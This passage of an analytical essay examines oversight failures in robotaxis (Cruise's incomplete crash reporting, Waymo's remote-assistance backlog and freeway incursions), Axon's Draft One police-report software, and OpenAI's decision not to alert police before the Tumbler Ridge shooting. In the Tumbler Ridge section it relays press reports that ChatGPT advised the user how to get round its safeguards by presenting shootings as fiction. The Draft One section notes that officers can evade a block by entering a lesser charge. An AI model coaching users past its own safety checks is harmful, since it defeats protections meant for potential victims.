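The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. At 3:45 a.m., a director of systems integrity worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved on with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this by the morning of 3 October.

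Cruise briefed several agencies that day. Its staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had asked in advance how the car moved after the impact and whether the software or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. In notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody from Cruise explained it to NHTSA when they met.

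| Audience | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, a full copy later that day, and a written report that left out the dragging |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The full video with connection problems, according to many Cruise staff; only part of it, according to the DMV |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, and a discussion of the dragging |
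| The press | A video that ended at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped completely straight after it |

Cruise's engineers also asked on 3 October whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case". The DMV received the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. By then its cars had been driving with the same collision software for 24 days after the crash. The recall covered all 950 units.

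The penalties that followed were mostly for the reporting. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order. In November 2024 the company also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation.

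This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle what each employee intended. But Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that its clients included Cruise and GM. Its judgment of motives deserves less trust than its account of the sequence of events, which is well documented.

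Cruise had a high-quality event log, but regulators could not read it without the company's help. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. NHTSA could check Cruise's written report only because it had also asked for the underlying recording.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city caused trouble by waiting for remote staff. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

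Waymo explained the cause in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it occasionally asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

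According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a later city hearing, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. City officials and the company agreed that there was too much reliance on these crews to move disabled cars.

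A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every two hours of driving, which makes 400 requests an hour. If an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request, five agents can handle 600 an hour. On a normal day, the agents are free a third of the time and cars rarely wait long.

Then the lights go out, and each car needs an answer after every 20 minutes of driving. If the cars all kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, four times what the agents can handle. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the fleet slows down to the agents' pace of ten answers a minute:

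average wait = (cars ÷ answers per minute) − driving time between requests = (800 ÷ 10) − 20 = 60 minutes

Each car now drives for 20 minutes and stands still for 60, so about 600 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment. Doubling the staff to ten would cut the average wait to 20 minutes, but keeping up would take 20 agents. Alternatively, if the cars asked in only one of every six such cases, the original five agents would cope as they do on a normal day.

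The calculation depends on all the cars needing help for the same reason at the same time. On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble mostly independently of each other, so a small team can serve a large fleet. A power cut can affect many cars at once. It may also slow the mobile data connections that carry pictures to the agents, so each answer would take longer.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its threshold thus predated the fleet's growth, as the sepsis alert's threshold at Michigan predated COVID-19. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right for the backlog, since the cars did what they were designed to do when unsure. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George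 Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance. One such rule could set a minimum ratio of staff to cars, but the invented example suggests that the ratio would have to cover the worst day, when the fleet may need several times its usual staff.

Clearing the streets was also a problem. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software presents each car as a separate case.

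Waymo decided to reduce the number of questions by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of stationary cars, which is itself a danger to anyone waiting for an ambulance. But it also means that the cars make more decisions alone on the days when the streets are least like normal. During the power cut, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. A car there has to recognise an officer's signal to stay put, and in November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet because the cars did not always do so.

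### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

That was one of two Waymo recalls in June 2026. The other covered over 3,800 cars because a software problem could send them into closed freeway construction zones at speed, as Dent reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026). Waymo had been having trouble on freeways since at least the spring.

The problem recurred in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Highway 280, a motorist filmed another Waymo trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

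Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error. If the software misclassifies a closed lane as open, it detects no uncertainty and so doesn't request help. People who learn about the error afterwards then have to decide whether to stop.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, affecting the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California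 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Perez found no stop of any kind in about 80% of 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm. The DMV's restriction after the Route 101 incident fit the problem better than its suspension of Cruise had. It acted six days after the incident, compared with 22 days after Cruise's crash, when it lacked a full account for much of that time. It withdrew permission for only one kind of road, so the cars could fall back on carrying passengers on city streets.

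*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the two recalls ten days after the ban. They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One dealt with the police hand signals and the other with closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo's filing with NHTSA contained no final fix.

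The freeway recall still had no fix on 30 November. Rollback would probably not have helped, because earlier software, recalled in June, had the same kind of fault. Until engineers fix the fault, the only remedy is to keep the cars off roads where it matters.

Waymo's overall record is a reason not to go further than that. The company wrote in December 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. It also stressed that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. By its own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If these are even roughly right, taking every Waymo car off the road would move passengers into more dangerous ones.

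An average over all miles is a poor guide to a single known fault, though. Cruise's managers also had an impressive average when they kept their fleet running in October 2023, since the crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A count of injury crashes also leaves out the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in December 2025.

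## Police reports drafted by AI: Axon's Draft One and the missing drafts

Draft One, a program that writes police reports, used to delete its first version of each report, the text an investigator would most want to see. After the Cruise crash of October 2023, by contrast, regulators could work out what had happened once they had the car's full recording. Draft One's maker, Axon, also makes the Taser and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police departments. When it launched Draft One in April 2024, it promised to save officers an hour or more of paperwork a day (Axon, 2024).

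Prosecutors rely on police reports to decide whom to charge, and judges rely on them to decide whom to release before trial, according to *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI-written reports. The officer who signs the report reviews the software's draft, and may be the only person who both saw the incident and reads the text before anyone relies on it.

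### From body camera to signed report

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can request a draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, describes the steps:

1. The officer selects one or more recordings.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words.
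3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. A language model turns the transcript and the officer's notes into a narrative, with placeholders marked "INSERT" where it lacks information.
5. The officer accepts or discards the draft, edits it, types their name under a statement, and submits it or copies it into the department's own records system.

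The software uses only the audio, so it cannot detect a gesture or weapon that nobody mentions. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see. The language model comes from OpenAI. Axon's product manager told OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024) that the company had "turned off the creativity" to keep the model to the transcript.

Draft One still makes mistakes. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*, an article in a Denver weekly, describes a demonstration by police in Arvada, Colorado, in which an intern pretended to report a stolen vehicle. She spelled out her invented surname as Martines, but the draft had "Martinez". A vape pen she said she had left in the vehicle became a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* cites a more serious error from a 2024 memo by prosecutors in King County, Washington. They had seen a report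 in which Draft One placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been.

### What the software kept and what it deleted

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once the officer pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a round table that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

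The software did log when an officer requested a draft, when the officer signed the statement, and when anyone changed the settings. But EFF found no way to export a list of all the officers who used Draft One or all the reports written with it. An auditor would have had to open the log of each officer or each report in turn.

A police department's ability to find its AI-written reports depended on whether it required a disclosure in them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required one at the bottom of each report, so its staff could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promoted most, required no disclosure and told EFF that they could not produce a list. Police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty until Axon exported the list for them. Axon explained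 that it tracked the use of Draft One internally, which gave it a better overview of AI-written reports than the police chief had. The 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, which closes this particular gap.

The larger gap concerned the wording, since nothing in the logs connected a sentence to its author.

| Who is asking | Question | What the logs showed in 2025 |
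|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Does this officer correct the drafts or just pass them on? | The officer requested a draft and signed the statement |
| Defence lawyer | Did the officer or the software write that my client "made a threatening gesture"? | Nothing about the wording |
| Auditor | What mistakes does the software make, and how many of them do officers miss? | Nothing about mistakes or corrections |

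The defence lawyer's question can matter when an officer's testimony contradicts the written report. In a scenario EFF describes, the officer blames the software for the contradictory passage, and nobody can prove otherwise. In *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024), Axon's chief executive discusses prosecutors' fear of an officer testifying that the AI wrote the report.

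### The comparison with a word processor

Axon responds that an officer reviews and signs every report and is responsible for all of it. Its user guide also points out that departments can use an audit trail to see when their officers have used the software. At the round table, a director at the company added that nobody requires officers to save every version of a report they write in a word processor.

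The comparison is fair for the officer's own edits, which police have never had to keep, but not for the first draft, because the officer did not write it. As EFF argues, the draft and the edited version come from two parties and could count as two records. A closer comparison would be a colleague who was not at the scene, listened to the recording and wrote the report for the officer to sign. A defence lawyer would want to know about that colleague and see what they had written.

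The recording survives, so anyone who doubts a sentence can check it against the audio. This settles many disputes about accuracy, but not disputes about whether the officer or the software chose the words. Running the software again would not settle those either, because a language model can produce a different text from the same recording.

Axon also argued on privacy grounds that drafts should not linger outside a department's own records system. This concern is reasonable, since drafts can contain victims' names and addresses. But departments already store video, which is far more intrusive, and protect it with access rules and deletion dates. There was no technical obstacle either. In a June document, Axon (2025) describes a voluntary data programme in which its software compares drafts with the reports that officers finally submitted and stores the results. The company could evidently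 make this comparison for product development, while most of its customers could not make it for oversight.

### Checking whether the officer has read the draft

Draft One has several pause points that withhold the text until the officer acts on it. Departments can turn some of them on or off.

| Pause point | What the officer must do to continue | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Deal with every "INSERT" marker | Whether the officer read the text in between |
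| Planted absurd errors (optional) | Delete all of them | Whether the officer would notice a plausible error |
| Minimum change of 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words (optional) | Change enough words, unless the department only recommends it | Whether the changes corrected anything |
| Blocked incident types | Enter an incident, charge and arrest status that the department allows | Whether the entry is true |
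| Signed statement | Type a name | Whether the officer read the draft |

The planted errors are absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of trained squirrels. They appear only after the officer has accepted the draft, and the software will not release the text until they are gone. This is a reasonable way to catch an officer who would otherwise file a report without reading it. But people can spot a squirrel while skimming, so finding one is weak evidence that they would notice an error like "Martinez". King County's prosecutors, who refuse police narratives written with AI, warned that some errors are so small that officers will miss them in review. AI also makes absurd mistakes that nobody planted, but these are easier to catch. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) retells a case from Heber City, Utah, in which an AI-written report said an officer had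 turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background.

Software engineers have a more informative version of this test, called error seeding. They plant realistic errors, count how many the reviewers find, and estimate from this how many real errors the reviewers have missed:

real errors missed = real errors found × (planted errors missed ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose a department plants 200 realistic errors in a month's drafts, and its officers correct 150 of them along with 600 of the software's own errors. They would have missed an estimated 600 × (50 ÷ 150) = 200 real errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The software would also have to remove any planted errors the officers missed before the reports were filed, and someone would need the first drafts to count the real corrections. Axon's version cannot produce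 such an estimate because every officer has to delete every absurd sentence it plants, which gives them all a perfect score.

The minimum-change rule measures how much of the draft an officer has altered, which is a poor guide to how carefully the officer has read it. The two corrections in the Arvada demonstration each changed one word. In a 400-word draft, the lowest threshold requires changes to 40 words, so an officer who read carefully and found only those two errors would fall short. An officer who missed errors could still reach 40 by moving a couple of sentences, because the software counts moved words as changed, or by filling four placeholders with ten words each. Deleting the planted errors does not count toward the threshold.

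Blocking certain types of incident may well prevent more harm than the other pause points, although it does not test whether officers read the draft. By default, Draft One refuses to write about felonies and incidents that led to an arrest, but departments can lift these limits. The block relies on what the officer enters, so an officer who gets a refusal can go back, enter a lesser charge and get a draft. The audit trail shows the change, but only a supervisor who looks for it will notice.

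In the statement, the officer affirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and would testify to its accuracy. This makes clear who is responsible, but a typed name is hardly better evidence of reading than the click with which Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document and revise it there. Draft One requires the signature when the officer copies the full text, so these officers vouch for edits they have not yet made. According to the guide, officers can also copy passages of up to 250 characters without signing, until they have copied half the draft.

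The logs now record both when the software produced a draft and when the officer signed it, so a reviewer could also check whether the officer had time to read it. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word draft takes about a minute and a half to read, so an officer who signs after 20 seconds cannot have read it all. A long gap doesn't show that the officer read the draft, because they may have been on the phone.

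According to Westword, Arvada and neighbouring Westminster had switched off the planted errors, an optional check that Frederick and Wheat Ridge used. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) covers a Mother Jones investigation, which found that many of the departments trying Draft One did not disclose that they were using AI.

One likely reason is time. Arvada's police say that Draft One makes report writing 50 to 60 per cent more efficient, but the only randomised trial that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could find showed no time saving. The committee suggested that careful review and editing may use up the time the software saves. If so, any safeguard that makes officers read more slowly reduces the time saving that the department is paying for.

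### California requires the first draft

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524, which regulates AI-written police reports, on 10 October 2025. The state's public defenders sponsored it, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The new rules, in Penal Code section 13663, took effect on 1 January 2026. An AI-written report must name the program and disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, together with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report.

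Utah had passed a milder law earlier in 2025, which requires a disclaimer and the officer's assurance of accuracy but does not require the draft to be kept. The California bill's author argued that existing products already had disclosure footers and audit trails. They did, but Draft One had no way to keep a draft, and EFF pointed out while the bill was pending that it would make any police use of the program unlawful.

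Citing the new legislation, Axon announced a feature for December 2025 that retains drafts. It is available only in the United States and is off by default so that departments can update their policies first. When it is on, the software saves the version the officer sees before accepting the draft. It does not save the officer's edits, the planted errors or the header and footer. New log entries record when somebody downloads or deletes a saved draft or changes the retention settings.

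A department can still lose drafts by choosing the wrong setting. One option deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on, which breaks California's rule if the department keeps the report longer than the recordings. In its guide, Axon tells departments in that position to keep all drafts indefinitely.

Departments can also comply by not using the software. On 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, the San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) informed all members that the department did not authorise any generative AI program for writing police reports. The order also explains Senate Bill 524, so the new duties were probably at least part of the reason.

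The statute also weakens Axon's original case for deleting drafts. It provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer cannot treat the software's mistakes as the officer's earlier claims.

### What the first draft reveals

A supervisor, defence lawyer or auditor who has the first draft can compare it with the final report. EFF expected this comparison to readily show which portions the officer wrote and which the computer wrote, and for some passages it does. The invented case below uses two errors from the Arvada demonstration, but here the officer misses one of them.

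| Recording | First draft | Final report | What comparing the two texts shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vape pen" | "Bank pen" | "Vape pen" | The officer corrected a mistake |
| "Martines", spelled out | "Martinez" | "Martinez" | Nothing, although both are wrong |
| The suspect denies taking the car | No mention | No mention | Nothing, although both leave out the denial |
| Silence | "He made a threatening gesture" | The same | The words were in the draft, but the software may have taken them from the officer's notes |
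| Silence | No mention | "His hands were shaking" | The officer added this, but only the video can confirm it |

Comparing the AI draft with the filed report shows what the officer changed, but not whether the unchanged passages are correct or whether the officer checked them. Someone has to compare both texts with the recording to find that out. Patterns across many reports reveal more. If an officer files fifty reports that match the drafts word for word apart from the placeholders, either all fifty drafts needed no corrections or the officer is not reading them.

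California's new law does not resolve the hardest case, the silent gesture. It defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but Draft One works the officer's typed and dictated notes into that text, then discards them and logs only that the officer provided some. A sentence in the saved draft may therefore be the software's guess from the audio or a rewording of the officer's own account. In departments that allow it, an officer can request a draft without any recording, so the notes are the only source.

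Saving the notes would fix this. Notes that the officer dictated before seeing the AI draft would also preserve their earlier recollection for comparison. The ACLU, another civil liberties group, worries that reading the draft can contaminate an officer's memory of the incident, which would undermine the officer's signed statement that the report matches their recollection.

Few outsiders will see these drafts. California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting such records, so journalists and researchers will mostly depend on what is disclosed in court.

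### Studies of accuracy

The best evidence on the quality of the finished reports comes from an experiment by the team of Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer. The team showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had on average 22 years' experience of approving reports. According to the ACLU, officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* covered the findings in May 2026.

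The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI, yet they rated those reports lower on accuracy. The estimated effect would move a median report to the 36th percentile. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably between the two groups.

The accuracy result had a p-value of 0.038, meaning that if AI made no difference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the supervisors rated six qualities, and six independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result by chance about a quarter of the time. All six estimates were unfavourable to AI, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. They probably are not, because a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seems to an experienced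 reader, whereas a direct test would count its errors against the footage. The study is therefore a warning sign but does not establish an error rate.

Its finding about approval is more troubling for oversight. In the experiment, supervisors trusted the AI-assisted reports less and rated them as less complete, as one would expect given that the software cannot see what happened. Yet they approved about 22% of reports at the first attempt, whether or not AI had helped to write them. In many departments, a supervisor's approval is the last pause point before a report becomes official.

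Axon's *Draft One* gives an overview of the company's own study, in which 24 outside experts rated police reports. They rated reports written with the software as better in terminology and coherence than reports by officers alone, and as similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity. They were not asked about accuracy.

Police in Lafayette have since complained about inaccuracies in Form One, a different Axon tool that fills in the fields of a report. According to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, the tool got names and number plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage, and one officer wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool. The complaints do not measure Draft One's accuracy, but they show that officers can notice errors when checking short, specific facts.

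### Axon's ethics board and its successor

In 2018 Axon set up an AI Ethics Board, an outside body that might have questioned the deletion of drafts before Draft One went on sale. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a pilot of a drone armed with a Taser. According to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, written by the board members who resigned, the company then announced, a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that it would develop the weapon for use in schools. The board had never evaluated that use, and nine of its 12 members resigned.

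That September, Axon (2022) merged the board with a community panel to form the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that mentions of the old board, including its published recommendations, appeared to be gone from the company's website. The new council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

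The council discussed Draft One, among other products. Axon credits it with prompting the quality study and tests for racial bias, and the launch announcement quotes a council member who praised the company's approach. A year later, Axon (2025) wrote of "extensive input" from the council and from police, and cited the default limits on felonies and arrests as an example of responsible design. These accounts, all from the company, describe advice on quality and bias but none on whether to keep the drafts, so it is unclear whether the council considered that question. If it did object, it had no power to hold the product back. California's legislature, by contrast, could outlaw the use of Draft One, and Axon added draft retention within three months of the bill's signing.

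## When to call the police: OpenAI's reporting threshold and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, for breaking its usage policy, and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and half-brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

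A robotaxi's remote staff have seconds to step in. OpenAI had eight months between the ban and the shooting.

### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so its staff can read only a tiny share of their conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company finds the dangerous ones and what it does next:

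1. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and other tools.
2. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a violation or passes the case on.
3. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
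4. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria.
5. If they see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

A ban stops ChatGPT from helping the user, and OpenAI can impose one without involving anyone else. But a dangerous user can still hurt people after a ban, and OpenAI can no longer see what they write. If OpenAI refers the user to the police, officers can visit them in person.

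OpenAI's threshold for a referral in June 2025 was "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter of 26 February from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's public wording in August 2025 was similar, and TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes it as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's account of the later changes suggests that reviewers had previously looked for a target, a means and a time.

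### What OpenAI confirmed and what others reported

OpenAI acknowledged the ban within two weeks of the shooting, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. The Wall Street Journal reported an internal dispute, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) and The Next Web both relay its account. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises the reporting on what the conversations contained, which comes mainly from the magazine Mother Jones.

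| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account, and people reviewed it for both a ban and a police referral | OpenAI's letter |
| OpenAI banned the account but found that it did not meet the threshold for referral | OpenAI's letter |
| About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence; some urged the company to call the police, and its leaders decided against it | Press reports |
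| The user had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public | OpenAI's letter |
| ChatGPT advised the user on getting round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional | Press reports |

OpenAI's software and reviewers caught the first account, and the company banned it. Its system for recognising banned users then missed the second account, but by then the company had already decided not to alert the police.

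The reported dispute was about whether the evidence met the threshold as well as where to set it. According to The Next Web, the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the standard OpenAI published two months later. Their leaders evidently read the same evidence differently. Better wording might have narrowed the disagreement, but somebody still had to apply it, and the people who had reviewed the conversations did not have the final say. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the reviewers had epistemic access and could recommend a referral, but lacked the causal power to make one.

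Reviewers who read violent material all day may come to see danger everywhere, and a mistaken referral can send police to an innocent person's home. Requiring senior staff to approve referrals protects against such mistakes, but each additional person who must agree makes it more likely that a real threat goes unreported. OpenAI could instead have sent disputed cases to an outside expert with a deadline for deciding, and recorded the reasons whenever a leader overruled the reviewers.

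The attack came eight months after the ban, so the leaders may have applied their standard correctly if "imminent" meant a danger within days. That standard suits a bomb threat, where the police must act within hours, but it is a poor fit for a teenager who may be months away from violence, because it rules out a referral while there is still time for a home visit or a check on the family's guns. It is not publicly known whether she was already planning an attack in June 2025.

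A referral might not have prevented the shooting. TechCrunch notes that local police already knew she was unstable, because they had come to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting, and she posted about guns on Reddit. The police had not prevented the attack with what they knew, but only they could have combined OpenAI's information with their knowledge of the fire. OpenAI's reviewers could not have known about the fire unless she mentioned it.

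### What OpenAI changed

In her letter to Solomon, O'Leary set out several changes:

- The criteria for referral are more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT even when there is a risk of imminent violence.
- Experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
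- It will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems.

She added that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today.

Some of these changes may predate the shooting. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, the account that OpenAI had banned in June already met them, but nobody seems to have looked at it again. A company that lowers a threshold can also apply the new one to recent cases that fell just short of the old one. This would have taken OpenAI fairly little work, since its staff had already assessed the banned accounts once and, according to The Next Web, it had kept the conversations.

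In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The Next Web points out that all the changes are voluntary, that OpenAI can reverse them at any time, and that its leaders can still overrule a recommendation to refer a case. Solomon said the commitments did not go far enough.

### The arithmetic of a lower threshold

Very few users plan attacks, so even accurate software mostly flags people who are not planning one. This is the difficulty with the obvious remedy after an attack, which is to report more users to the police.

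Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and one in a million of them is planning an attack in a given year. The software catches half of these planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everybody else:

planners flagged = 1,000 × 50% = 500

others flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.01% ≈ 100,000

If the company forwarded every flag, the police would receive about 100,500 reports, and only one in 201 would concern a real planner. The software would also miss 500 planners.

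Human review can improve this greatly. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags but also mistakenly dismiss 10% of the true ones. Suppose investigators then dismiss 90% of the remaining false flags and another 10% of the true ones.

| Cases the company refers | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated flag | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
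| Those that pass the first review | 450 | 1,000 | 31% | 550 |
| Those that also pass the investigation | 405 | 100 | 80% | 595 |

The last two rows show the effect of a lower threshold. If the company referred every case that passed the first review, the police would learn of 45 more planners and 900 more innocent people, or 20 innocent people for each additional planner. The reported dispute at OpenAI concerned a case of this kind, which had alarmed the reviewers but did not convince their leaders to refer it.

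Whether 20 to one is acceptable depends on what the police do with a referral. If an officer checks existing records and makes a calm visit, many people would accept the ratio to prevent a mass shooting. If armed officers search the house, the false reports could get people hurt. OpenAI therefore cannot choose a sensible threshold without knowing how the police will respond, which is one reason a direct contact is useful. The company may also be applying the same criteria in countries where the police respond differently.

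Finding enough reviewers need not be an obstacle. At 20 minutes a case, the first review in the example would take 33,500 hours, or a year's work for about 19 people. They could still fall behind if many flags arrived at once, as Waymo's remote agents did during the San Francisco power cut.

Public pressure will tend to lower the reporting threshold, because an attacker whom a chatbot company misses makes international news, while a user it wrongly reports may never find out why the police came. The reverse was true of the sepsis alerts at Michigan, where staff noticed the false alarms but not the missed cases.

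### The privacy objection

In the example, staff read the private conversations of 100,000 people who were not planning anything. Later stages of review keep most of them from being reported to the police, but the company has already intruded on their privacy. Many of them will have mentioned violence for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's examples are questions about the news, expressions of fear or anger, and fiction.

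Monitoring may also drive away the people it is meant to find. A user in distress who expects a stranger to read the conversation may say less or switch to a service with less monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge case offers some evidence that users switch, though the shooter was apparently reacting to ChatGPT's more cautious answers rather than to monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI told a court that she disliked the updates of autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

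Legal duties could make the intrusion worse. An opinion article in the Epoch Times on the AI provisions of a Canadian bill warns that vague duties, backed by heavy fines, would give AI companies a strong reason to be cautious. Companies would probably report too many users, since they could be fined for failing to report a dangerous user, while the harm from a false report would fall on the person reported.

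One reply is that human review in stages limits how many reports are made and how many people see a conversation. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality rules. These safeguards protect users against leaks and against reviewers reading conversations out of curiosity, but they depend on OpenAI following its own rules, and outsiders have little way to check that it does.

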